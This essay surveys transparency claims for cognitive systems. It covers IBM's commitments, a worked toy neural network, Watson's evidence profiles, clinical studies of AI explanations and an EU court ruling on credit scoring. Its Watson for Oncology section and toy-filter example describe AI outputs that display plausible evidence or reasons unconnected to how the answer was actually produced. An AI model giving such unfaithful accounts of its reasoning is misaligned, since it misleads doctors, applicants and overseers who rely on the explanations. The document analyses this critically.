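# Transparency as a claimed attribute of cognitive systems, and how far learned systems can be explained

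## What makers of cognitive systems promised, and why learned systems make it hard

A cognitive system is a computer system that its makers describe as able to learn, reason and cope with situations its designers did not plan for. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence and the mind. IBM adopted it for Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and for the products it later sold under that name. Many descriptions of cognitive systems add that the system, or the company behind it, can show how a decision came about, which is usually called transparency.

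The two claims are hard to reconcile. If an ordinary payroll program deducts an unexpected amount, a programmer can find the line of code responsible, because a person wrote it. The rules in a system that learns exist only as a large set of numbers produced by training, and the engineers who trained it cannot simply read an explanation from those numbers.

### A definition that includes explanation

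The demand for explanation is older than Watson. In 2002 DARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the US military, set up an initiative on cognitive systems. Brachman and Lemnios (2002), who headed the office in charge, called in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* for systems that could learn from experience and advice, explain what they were doing and why, and recover when their reasoning reached a dead end. Many computer systems had grown so large that people could hardly understand or maintain them, and a machine that could explain itself, they reasoned, might take over some of that work.

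*A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Vernon, Metta and Sandini, 2007) reports Ronald Brachman's definition of a cognitive computer system as one that reasons, learns from experience, improves with time, responds intelligently to things it has never met, and can explain what it is doing and why. Being able to explain itself would help the system notice that its approach to a task was going wrong, or that it needed more information. The survey presents this definition as going further than its own view, in which the hallmark of a cognitive system is only that it works in circumstances its designers did not plan for.

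Others differed on whether cognitive systems must explain themselves. Nirenburg (2017), in *Cognitive Systems*, gave explaining equal weight with understanding and learning among the things such a system should do, and added that the AI of his day was not good at it. That complaint is now partly out of date, because a language model will write out reasons for almost any answer it gives. Meanwhile, an industry working group with members from IBM, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, among others, had drawn up a definition for judging whether a product counts as cognitive. According to KMWorld's *Cognitive computing*, the product must be adaptive, interactive, able to remember earlier exchanges, and sensitive to context. The definition does not require explanation, so a product could meet it without being able to explain anything it did.

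### What IBM put in writing

IBM made several commitments on transparency, and their wording changed over time. *Your cognitive future*, a March 2015 IBM report for executives considering buying a cognitive system, recommends such systems for work that needs "transparency and supporting evidence" behind answers with a confidence score, such as diagnosing a patient or advising on complicated regulations. Transparency there means something provided alongside an answer. IBM also told buyers in the report that these systems are trained and not programmed, that they deal in probabilities, and that none will ever be right 100 percent of the time. Francesca Rossi, then a professor at Padova and Harvard, commented in the report that people would need to trace why a machine made a recommendation if they were to trust it. IBM itself was vaguer, saying that organisations that let machines decide on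 their own "may need" policies for such tracing.

John Kelly, IBM's senior vice president for research, made the learning part of the promise without qualification. In *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an article for the Computing Research Association, he wrote that cognitive systems learn and reason from their interactions and experiences "rather than being explicitly programmed".

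On 17 January 2017 Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, presented three principles for the "cognitive era" to the company's employees, as Fortune (2017) reported. The second was transparency. The full text, IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, lists three commitments under that heading. IBM will make clear when and for what purposes it applies AI, and will also make clear the major sources of data and expertise behind a system and the methods used to train it. The third commitment is to make clear the principle that clients own their business models and intellectual property, which has little to do with how a system works. None of the three covers how a system reached a particular decision, so a company could keep them all and still be unable to explain any of its system's recommendations.

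A year later Rometty went much further, writing in the World Economic Forum's *We need a new era of data responsibility* (2018) that companies must explain why their algorithms make the decisions they do, and that the products of a company that can't "shouldn't be on the market".

IBM's current statement of principles falls somewhere between the two. It says technology companies must be clear about who trains their AI systems, what data they used and, most importantly, "what went into their algorithm's recommendations". The phrase is loose enough that a list of the data fields a system took in would arguably satisfy it, though such a list wouldn't show what the system did with them. An older, undated edition of the page, from Rometty's time as chief executive, contains the same sentence. Both editions also declare IBM's "firm support" for policies that will ensure people understand how a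 system came to a conclusion, which is much easier than providing that understanding.

IBM has asked for more in other documents. One of its design guides requires an AI that helps with highly sensitive decisions to be able to give users a sufficient explanation of the recommendation, the data and the reasoning. It also requires the team to keep a record of the decision process that others can verify. IBM's page of "pillars" for trustworthy AI treats transparency and explainability as separate properties, while the 2017 text made commitments only on transparency. The page describes transparency as coming mainly from disclosure, and explainability as a system's ability to explain how and why it reached a particular conclusion. IBM expects explainability of any system on the market whose recommendations could seriously affect individuals. The strongest wording is in the framework on IBM's website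 in October 2026, when Rossi was a co-chair of the company's Responsible Technology Board. In that framework, IBM holds that information about a technology's "inner workings" should be available.

The product that went with the promises was more modest. SCC's *IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI*, a repost of an IBM press release, describes a cloud service that shows which factors weighed for or against a recommendation, how confident the system is, and the basis for that confidence. This information is useful, but whether the factors shown are the ones that influenced the model's recommendation depends on how the software worked them out. Customers cannot tell from IBM's statements of principle, which contain no test that an explanation could fail.

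### Four things that go by one name

Claims of transparency are unclear partly because these texts use "transparency" and related words to mean at least four different things. A company can supply one of them while its customers believe they have received another.

- Disclosure is information about the system as a whole: its purpose, its data, how its makers trained it. The maker might publish that it trained the filter on two million messages that users had marked as wanted or unwanted.
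- Displayed evidence is whatever appears beside the answer, such as sources, scores or a confidence value. The spam folder might show "97% likely spam" and highlight the word "prize".
- The mechanism is the set of internal steps that in fact produced the output. For the filter, this is the calculation that ran from the contents of the message to the verdict.
- A self-report is what the system itself puts out about how it reached its answer. The filter might print a line: "Moved to spam because it promises a prize."

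IBM's 2017 principle promises disclosure. The 2015 report is mostly about displaying evidence, as Watson did by showing users its sources and confidence values. Brachman's definition requires a system to report on itself and assumes that the report will be true. Only the phrase about inner workings comes close to addressing the mechanism.

The mechanism is special among these because the others can be right or wrong about it. The highlighted word and the printed line both suggest a cause. If the filter's calculation depended on something else, both are misleading, however sensible they look. Even if the disclosure about two million messages is accurate, it would not help anyone find out what the calculation depended on.

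### Symbols that people can read, and networks that they can't

How hard it is to examine a system's mechanism depends on how the system was created. Vernon and colleagues sort cognitive systems into two broad classes. In a cognitivist system, rules operate on symbols, and usually a human designer has supplied the symbols and decided what they refer to. One of their examples is a program that turns video of road traffic into a structured description of what the vehicles are doing, and then into a logic program. A person can inspect such a system, find the symbol for a vehicle and see which rule used it.

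In an emergent system, behaviour arises from training or self-organisation in a network of many simple parts that work at the same time. Neural networks are the main example. The system's representations are held in the state of the whole network, and Vernon and his co-authors call them "inaccessible to direct human interpretation". Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) reach the same conclusion in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, a survey of 84 cognitive architectures. They write that an emergent system "loses its transparency" because its knowledge no longer consists of separate symbols and is instead distributed throughout the network.

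Vernon and his co-authors give the standard reason for not relying on symbols alone. A designer's symbols suit the conditions for which they were written, and as the world departs from those conditions, the system perceives things its symbols can't express. Programmers then have to add more hand-written knowledge. Kotseruba and Tsotsos likewise find symbolic systems good at planning and reasoning, but weaker at perception and in changing surroundings. Brachman's definition is therefore harder to satisfy than it looks, because emergent systems are better suited to coping with the unforeseen, while cognitivist systems are better suited to explaining themselves.

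Engineers can combine the two, and most of the 84 designs are hybrids of some kind. In a typical hybrid robot, a neural network processes the camera image and a symbolic planner chooses the action. People can inspect the planner's steps. But if the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the planner's record will show a flawless plan for avoiding an obstacle, and nobody can read the network to explain its mistake. Nirenburg preferred to build systems from knowledge that makes sense to people. He conceded that the collaborative translation system in his example did not exist, and that learned systems were outperforming hand-crafted ones with much less human labour.

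A spam filter on a server belongs with the emergent systems only because nobody wrote its internal representations. Vernon and his co-authors also expect an emergent system to have a body and to act in real time, and the filter does neither. Their remark about inaccessibility is part of a contrast between two schools of thought, and they ran no experiment to find out how much a determined person could work out about a trained network. They also qualified the remark with the word "direct". Nobody can read a network as one reads a rulebook, but that does not rule out interpreting it indirectly, with tools.

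### How a neural network computes and learns

To see what the instruments would have to do, it helps to have a network small enough to follow by hand.

A neural network is a calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total, often after a simple operation such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The number a unit produces for a particular input is its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

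Shrink the mail filter, then, to three inputs. Let p be 1 if the message mentions a prize, n be 1 if the sender posted it at night, and k be 1 if the sender is known to the recipient. Each is 0 otherwise. There are two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, p + 3n − 2)

h₂ = max(0, 2k)

y = 2h₁ − 3h₂ − 1

The filter moves a message to the spam folder if y is greater than zero. For a message that promises a prize, comes at night and has an unknown sender, the first hidden unit has activation 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 and the second has activation 0. This gives y = 4 − 0 − 1 = 3, so the message goes to spam.

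Nobody chose the numbers 3 and −2. Training starts from arbitrary weights, feeds the network examples with known answers, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If, partway through training, the weight w from h₁ to the output is 0.1 instead of 2, the same message gives y = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. With a target of +1 for spam, the error is 1.8. A simple learning rule changes w by the product of a small step size, the error and the activation that w multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 1.8 × 2 = 0.36. The weight rises to 0.46, and the same message would now score −0.08, closer to the target. The other weights change in the same pass, and after many thousands of such corrections the filter sorts mail well.

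That rule works for weights that lead straight to the output, where the error is visible. For weights further in, the share of the error depends on how strongly their unit feeds into the output, so the procedure multiplies the error by the outgoing weight as it works backwards. The weight from "sent at night" to h₁ would change by 0.1 × 1.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.018. This procedure is called backpropagation. In the networks of the late 1950s, as Vernon and colleagues recount, learning could adjust only the last set of weights, from the hidden units to the output, and a designer fixed the earlier ones. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how little such networks could learn, and research suffered. Backpropagation made its impact in the mid-1980s by letting training adjust the inner weights too. The networks became far more capable, but designers no longer determined what the hidden units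 respond to.

### What would count as explaining it

An engineer who has a trained network can print every weight, record every activation, and run the same message twice and get the same figures. Brain scientists have nothing like this access to a brain. But the engineer still lacks a way to translate the numbers into something a person can follow.

Researchers build such translations from features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name. In the toy filter it could be a single unit. h₂ is active exactly when the sender is known, so "known sender" is a good name for it. h₁ is harder to name. Its activation is 1 for a night-time message without a prize, 2 for a night-time message with one, and 0 for a daytime message with one. "Sent at night" is roughly right but leaves out the effect of the prize. A circuit is a set of connected features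 or components that carry out one computation, such as the path from the hour of sending through h₁ to the verdict. In a network with billions of weights, a nameable feature usually involves many units, and one unit takes part in many features. Researchers therefore have to search for features with tools such as sparse dictionaries, which rewrite the activations at any one time as a combination of a few features from a learned list.

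The names come from people. Vernon and his co-authors emphasize that it is an outside observer who attributes meaning to the states of a connectionist network. Since an observer can attribute any meaning, it is better to test the attribution than to give up on it.

The filter's printed line, that it moved the message because of the prize, would convince most people, since spam does promise prizes. That makes the explanation plausible, but a plausible explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the mechanism. Removing the word lowers h₁ to 1 and the score y from 3 to 1, so the word played some part, but the message is still classified as spam. If the word stays and the hour changes to daytime, h₁ drops to 0 and y to −1, and the message goes to the inbox. The hour therefore decided the outcome, but it is missing from the printed line. Evidently a lot of the spam in the training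 data arrived at night.

Those tests changed only the message and looked at the verdict. An explanation computed this way, from outside the system and after the event, is called a post-hoc explanation. It can show which parts of an input made a difference. But in a large network, changing one word changes a vast number of activations at once, and testing from outside doesn't show which internal steps carried the effect.

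Researchers test such an explanation by intervention, changing an internal value to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If h₁ is held at zero while the night-time message stays the same and the rest of the calculation runs, the score becomes −1 and the message goes to the inbox, so the original verdict did depend on the path through h₁. If h₂ stands for "known sender", setting it to 2 should make the filter treat a stranger as a friend, and it does, giving y = 4 − 6 − 1 = −3. Because this prediction could have failed, its success supports the label much more strongly than an apparent fit with the messages somebody happened to look at.

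Interventions can mislead too. If training had produced a second unit that also responds to the hour, switching off h₁ might have left the verdict unchanged, and a careless experimenter would have concluded that h₁ did nothing. An experimenter may also set a unit to a value that never occurs in normal use, in which case the network's response reveals little about normal use. A test on one message supports the explanation only for that message, and a claim about the whole filter would need many more tests. Readers can work out the toy filter's mechanism because its weights are printed above. A customer who buys a cognitive system as a service typically sees only its answers and whatever evidence the supplier displays, and cannot hold an activation at zero.

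## IBM Watson's displayed evidence, on Jeopardy! and in cancer care

IBM's researchers described the first Watson in enough detail for outsiders to compare what it showed people with what it computed. The two matched fairly well in the quiz machine, but much less well in the medical product that IBM later sold under the same name.

On *Jeopardy!* three contestants race to press a buzzer after hearing a clue. A correct response earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses the same amount, so contestants do better to stay silent when they are likely to be wrong. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that to compete with champions, a machine would have to answer about 70 percent of the questions, get more than 80 percent of those right, and take three seconds or less. An older IBM question-answering system, after four weeks of adaptation, got 13 percent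 of 500 sample clues right. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, since it was right less than half the time even on the 5 percent of clues where its confidence was highest.

The team then rebuilt nearly everything. The result was DeepQA, the architecture behind Watson, in which no single component settles on an answer.

### From a clue to a confidence value

One clue in the paper is "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." Before searching for an answer, DeepQA parses the sentence and picks out the word for the type of thing the answer must be, here "country", which the engineers call the lexical answer type. It also looks for the focus, the phrase that the answer can replace to turn the clue into a statement ("this country"), and for relations between the things named, such as one territory bordering another. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500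 different answer types, and looking the answer up directly in a database worked for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

Watson next generated candidate answers. It had no web access during play, so it searched text that IBM had stored beforehand, including encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. It took several hundred candidates from the titles of matching documents, from names in matching passages and, for a few answer types such as countries, from fixed lists. If the right answer was not among them, no later step could recover it, and the team tuned the search until the top 250 candidates included the right answer for about 85 percent of questions.

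Examining hundreds of candidates thoroughly would take too long, so a "soft filter" first runs some quick tests, such as estimating how likely a candidate is to be a country. Roughly 100 candidates pass and are examined in detail. The others go straight to the final merging stage.

For each candidate that passes, Watson searches again with the candidate's name added to the query, then runs more than 50 scorers, components that each rate one aspect of the evidence. Ferrucci and colleagues show why it needs so many with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", for which the search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scorer counts the words that the clue and sentence share, giving more weight to rare words, and another measures the longest similar stretch of text. Both score Ford and Nixon nearly the same because both names are in the sentence.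 A third compares the grammatical and logical structure, identifies Nixon as the one pardoned, and rates Ford lower. Other scorers check facts such as dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and date checking eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

Watson then merges candidates that are different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and pools their scores. What remains is to turn each candidate's list of scores into a single number. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, give the calculation. If x₁ to xₙ are a candidate's scores and β₁ to βₙ are weights, the total evidence is

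E = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

and a logistic function turns it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

When E is zero, the confidence is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as E grows. The weights and the constant β₀ came from training on 25,000 clues from past broadcasts, for which the right and wrong answers were known. Watson chose the candidate with the highest score and pressed the buzzer if the confidence exceeded a threshold set by a separate game-strategy program. IBM's researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees for this step, but the simple formula did best. The 2010 paper describes a more layered system, with intermediate models for groups of scores and separate models for different classes of question, such as puzzles.

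### Why Argentina and not Bolivia

The team grouped the scores into an "evidence profile", a bar chart with one set of bars per candidate, to show developers and users how Watson decided between them. The profile for the Chile clue has five dimensions: location, passage support, popularity, source reliability, and taxonomic fit (whether the candidate is the right type of thing). Bolivia scores high on popularity because its border dispute with Chile was often in the news, and a plain search engine would have favoured it for that reason. Argentina, the correct answer, has stronger support in location, passages and source reliability.

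Some invented numbers show how such a profile relates to the result. Suppose there are only three dimensions and β₀ is −3.

| Dimension | Weight | Argentina | Bolivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Passage support | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Popularity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Argentina's total is 1.8 + 2.4 + 0.25 − 3 = 1.45, which gives a confidence of about 0.81. Bolivia's is 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.45 − 3 = −0.95, which gives about 0.28. Because the model only adds these terms, anyone who has the weights can work out exactly how much each dimension contributed and what would change the answer. For example, Bolivia would overtake Argentina if the weight on popularity rose above 6.5.

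A person can read this profile because people designed its categories. An engineer wrote a scorer for location because the team had decided that location was relevant, so the score had a meaning before training, and training determined only how much it should count. Readers don't have to guess what the score stands for, as they do with a hidden unit in a neural network. Ferrucci and colleagues write that the profile "shows why" Watson ranks Argentina first. That is a fair claim about the last step of the calculation, and most later systems can't explain as much.

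The profile leaves a good deal out. Each bar combines several scorers, and the Nixon example shows how much can depend on which scorers contributed most to the total. "Passage support" could be high because the logical structure matched or merely because many words did. The vertical axis is labelled only "relative strength", so a user can't separate the strength of the evidence from the weight the model gave it. The only rationale for the weights is that they worked on old clues. The chart also covers only candidates that Watson found. If the search had missed Argentina, nothing in Bolivia's profile would have indicated that the right answer was absent.

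IBM tested Watson's mechanism by intervention, though on components and not on single answers. Murdock and Tesauro describe switching off a group of components that check whether a candidate answer is of the right type. Precision fell at every level of confidence, and it fell more when Watson answered only the 70 percent of clues it was most confident about than when it answered all of them. So these components helped both to choose answers and to estimate how good those answers were. Ferrucci and colleagues ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years. They warn that the effect of any one algorithm changed as the team added others that overlapped with it. Duplicate units cause the same difficulty in a neural network.

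The team could also test whether Watson's confidence values were accurate, and did so constantly. Suppose two systems would each get 40 percent of questions right if they answered all of them. If each answers only the half it is most confident about, a system with perfect confidence estimates gets 80 percent of those right, while one with worthless estimates still gets 40 percent. By 2010 Watson was answering 70 percent of questions with about 85 percent precision. Its confidence therefore indicated how likely an answer was to be right, but did not explain how Watson had reached it.

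Murdock and Tesauro wrote that a commercial tool based on Watson would be of little use if it found correct answers but could not convince users of them. They said success at convincing users is hard to measure because it is so subjective. Evidence that convinces users is plausible in the sense used earlier for the spam filter, but Murdock and Tesauro did not require it to match the mechanism that produced the answer.

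### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments to cancer doctors, put this to the test. A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The screen then listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) and red (not recommended), together with relevant studies. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient for this and related products.

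The health news organisation STAT investigated Watson's cancer care product in 2017, and Scientific American reprinted its report as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The product's recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen physicians at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. When a user asked for advice, the system also searched the published literature, some of which the hospital had selected, and displayed studies that supported the recommendation but had played no part in producing it.

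STAT's reporters sat in on a session in which three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers prepared the system for bladder cancer. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a tumour persists through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon doubted that removing the bladder would help such patients. The radiation oncologist said that evidence was lacking, which made it hard to know whether to mark a treatment green, as recommended. The group made a decision anyway. Later sessions were to reinforce the training with real cases from the hospital, but these would still teach the system which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred rather than which patients lived longer.

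In July 2018 STAT added, citing internal IBM documents, that the training had relied on synthetic cases (patients made up by doctors) instead of real patient records. The recommendations were therefore even less connected to the clinical evidence shown on the screen.

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors normally use taxanes, a type of chemotherapy drug, only if the cancer has spread there. As supporting evidence, Watson displayed a study showing that taxanes work in patients whose cancer *had* spread to the lymph nodes. Kang could not find out why the system had recommended the drug for his patients.

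On *Jeopardy!*, Watson used the passages it retrieved to score possible answers, so deleting the ones about Argentina's border would have lowered Argentina's score. The cancer product also displayed evidence, but if STAT's description is right, the studies it listed did not show how it had reached its recommendation. On that account, deleting every taxane study from the library would have shortened the list without changing the recommendation. If the doctors in New York had trained the system differently, the recommendation would have changed, and the search would have found other studies to go with it.

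People who used the system, or ran hospitals that did, drew the wrong conclusion from what they saw. Staff at a Florida hospital told STAT that they described Watson to patients as a worldwide consultation. The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed it reflected how clinicians around the world treat colon cancer and what had worked best. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's Watson Health division, did not correct this impression when asked whether training at a single hospital introduced bias. She said that "the sheer amount of data" removed it. IBM later claimed that she had been talking about Watson in general.

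Some doctors still found the literature search useful. An oncologist in Florida said the articles gave him more confidence in a treatment his team had already identified, and doctors in Taiwan and South Korea valued the time it saved. The risk was greatest where nobody could notice a mismatch like Kang's. A hospital in Mongolia's capital with no oncologists followed Watson's recommendations nearly 100 percent of the time. Its patients may well have been better off with Watson than with generalists alone, as the manager of the Watson programme at its sister hospital in Thailand argued. But a generalist reading a taxane study is unlikely to spot that it concerns a different kind of patient.

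Most published research on the product measured how often it agreed with doctors. In an unpublished Danish study the rate was about 33 percent, and the hospital decided not to buy the product. Elsewhere the rate was as high as 96 percent for some cancers. These differences may just reflect how closely local doctors follow guidelines similar to those in New York, which they may have good reason not to do. Agreement also doesn't show why the system made a recommendation, so even a rate of 96 percent is no evidence that the system based its recommendations on the studies it displayed.

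IBM replied that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the product before hospitals used it, that an international group of advisers was giving feedback, and that hospitals could adapt the system to local practice. It also pointed to data it had presented at industry gatherings and in peer-reviewed journals. STAT had found only conference abstracts, all but one of them from studies that involved IBM staff or a paying customer. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, rejected the idea that the company should have run a clinical trial first, and compared it to demanding a randomised trial of parachutes. The hospital said the literature it supplied included international journals such as the *Lancet* and the *BMJ*. Andrew Seidman, one of its lead trainers, did not dispute that the hospital's preferences determined the recommendations. He called this "a very unapologetic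 bias" because it came from vast experience, and he wanted doctors who lacked that experience to benefit from it. This is a respectable case for the product, but labelling the recommendations "what doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering would do" would have presented it more accurately than a list of studies did.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong model?

Kang caught the mismatch because he knew the field. To test whether clinicians in general can use an explanation to detect a bad recommendation, researchers can deliberately give them a bad model.

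Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested AI explanations with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. As The Hospitalist reported, each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanations were images marking what the model had relied on. The researchers used some ordinary models and some they had made systematically biased.

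With an ordinary model and explanations, accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above what the clinicians managed alone. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). This result is discouraging because the explanations pointed to the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* mentions images that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on the diagnosis. A clinician who had taken the highlighting seriously would have had good reason to discard the prediction. Unlike the evidence displayed by the cancer product, which was unrelated to its mechanism, these explanations revealed something real about how the model worked.

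Explanations in words might be easier to use than highlighted images. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short text and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct the model's errors.

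The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis, although the second figure has a wide 95 percent confidence interval (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's mistakes.

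Their own figures only partly support that. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who had seen its reasoning accepted it 30.4 percent of the time. Those who had seen the bare diagnosis did so 25.0 or 30.6 percent of the time, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. So the reasoning made radiologists no better at rejecting errors than the bare diagnosis did. They did better with it only in comparison with the list of five, where they accepted a wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of cases. The model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, so none of these rates is very reliable.

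The reasoning seems to have helped by getting radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, and its quality hardly affected whether they did. They followed a correct diagnosis 90.8 percent of the time when the explanation was right and 94.0 percent when it was wrong. Some of the advantage also came from the model, which diagnosed 80 percent of cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 percent when it didn't. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the output. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, though they point out that this excludes the cases where the model's help mattered most. They also acknowledge that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its diagnosis, so a radiologist who checks the reasoning may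 be checking something that didn't produce the diagnosis.

Other studies suggest that explanations bring modest gains at best. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations added. Thirty-four improved, but 20 got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy unaided, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when an explanation was added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

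*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, counted 13 studies that measured performance with AI that explained its advice. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. More encouragingly, clinicians in two studies trusted the AI less when they saw it explain incorrect advice. Counting studies ignores their size and quality, and "explanation" covers anything from a coloured overlay to a paragraph of text. Still, on this evidence, a hospital has little reason to rely on displayed explanations as its safeguard against a faulty model.

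### IBM's score for transparency

IBM can now rest its claim to transparency on its score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rather than on Watson. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for their main foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that underlies today's chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 out of 100. The average over 13 companies was about 41, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) calls IBM's score the highest in the index's three editions, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* puts IBM's lead over the next developer at 23 points. The average fell from 58 the year before, but part of the fall may be due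 to changes in the indicators, which the researchers rewrote and in several cases made stricter.

The score was based on Granite 3.3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* reports that IBM has since released Granite 4.0 with machine-readable details of the model and its datasets.

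The index measures what companies disclose about the resources that went into a model, the model and its release, and what happens once people use it. Its indicators include the size of the training data, the web crawlers that collected it, the electricity and water the final training run consumed, the risks the developer assessed, and whether whistleblowers have protection. A company can earn a point by stating clearly that it doesn't do something. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM earned the point for users' data by declaring that it does not train Granite on the prompts customers enter on its watsonx platform. This is close to what IBM promised in its 2017 principles, and by this measure the company has kept that promise better than any competitor.

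None of the 100 indicators covers whether anyone can explain how the model arrived at a particular answer. The closest ones cover the architecture, the text a model writes on the way to an answer, and whether the developer has released the weights. A bank clerk who doubts something Granite has written will therefore find nothing about it in IBM's report, even if the report is complete. But Wan and colleagues class IBM among the developers with open models, so a researcher can download Granite's weights, record the model's activations and change them to see what happens to the output, which no hospital could do with Watson for Oncology.

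## A credit refusal in Austria and the explanation the law requires

Like those hospitals, an applicant refused credit by a computer can't look inside the model. But in the European Union she has a legal right to an explanation, and in 2025 the EU's highest court had to decide what that explanation must contain.

### Refused a contract for €10 a month

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with the applicant, whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

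CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the requirement applies to decisions that a company makes about someone by purely automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that credit scoring is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score in its dealings with the customer, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. In that situation, a credit agency cannot sidestep the requirement by arguing that it only calculates a number and that the phone company decides.

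D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from giving CK more than she already had, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but D&B gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so, saying D&B had already done enough.

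CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to hand over. The expert said this included the personal data that D&B had turned into factors (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert added that D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

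She had good reason to want a check, because the information D&B had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" is a plausible explanation of a credit score, but apparently it did not describe how hers was produced. The Vienna court reasoned that the right would be useless if companies could satisfy the law with incorrect information.

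### What the court asked for

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. The judges added that if D&B reached its real verdict on CK by a method other than equal weighting, it has to explain the difference.

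The court derived the required content of the explanation from its purpose. The GDPR lets a person state her view of an automated decision and contest it, and she can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, even when the calculation is hard to explain. A company does not meet this duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail.

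To find out why a message was misfiled, its recipient would have to do some arithmetic even with the toy mail filter's short formula, and she would have no realistic chance if the filter had millions of weights.

The judges were less definite about what would suffice. At one point they wrote that a person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A list of data fields would nearly achieve that, but their main ruling requires more. For credit profiles, they suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have led to a different result.

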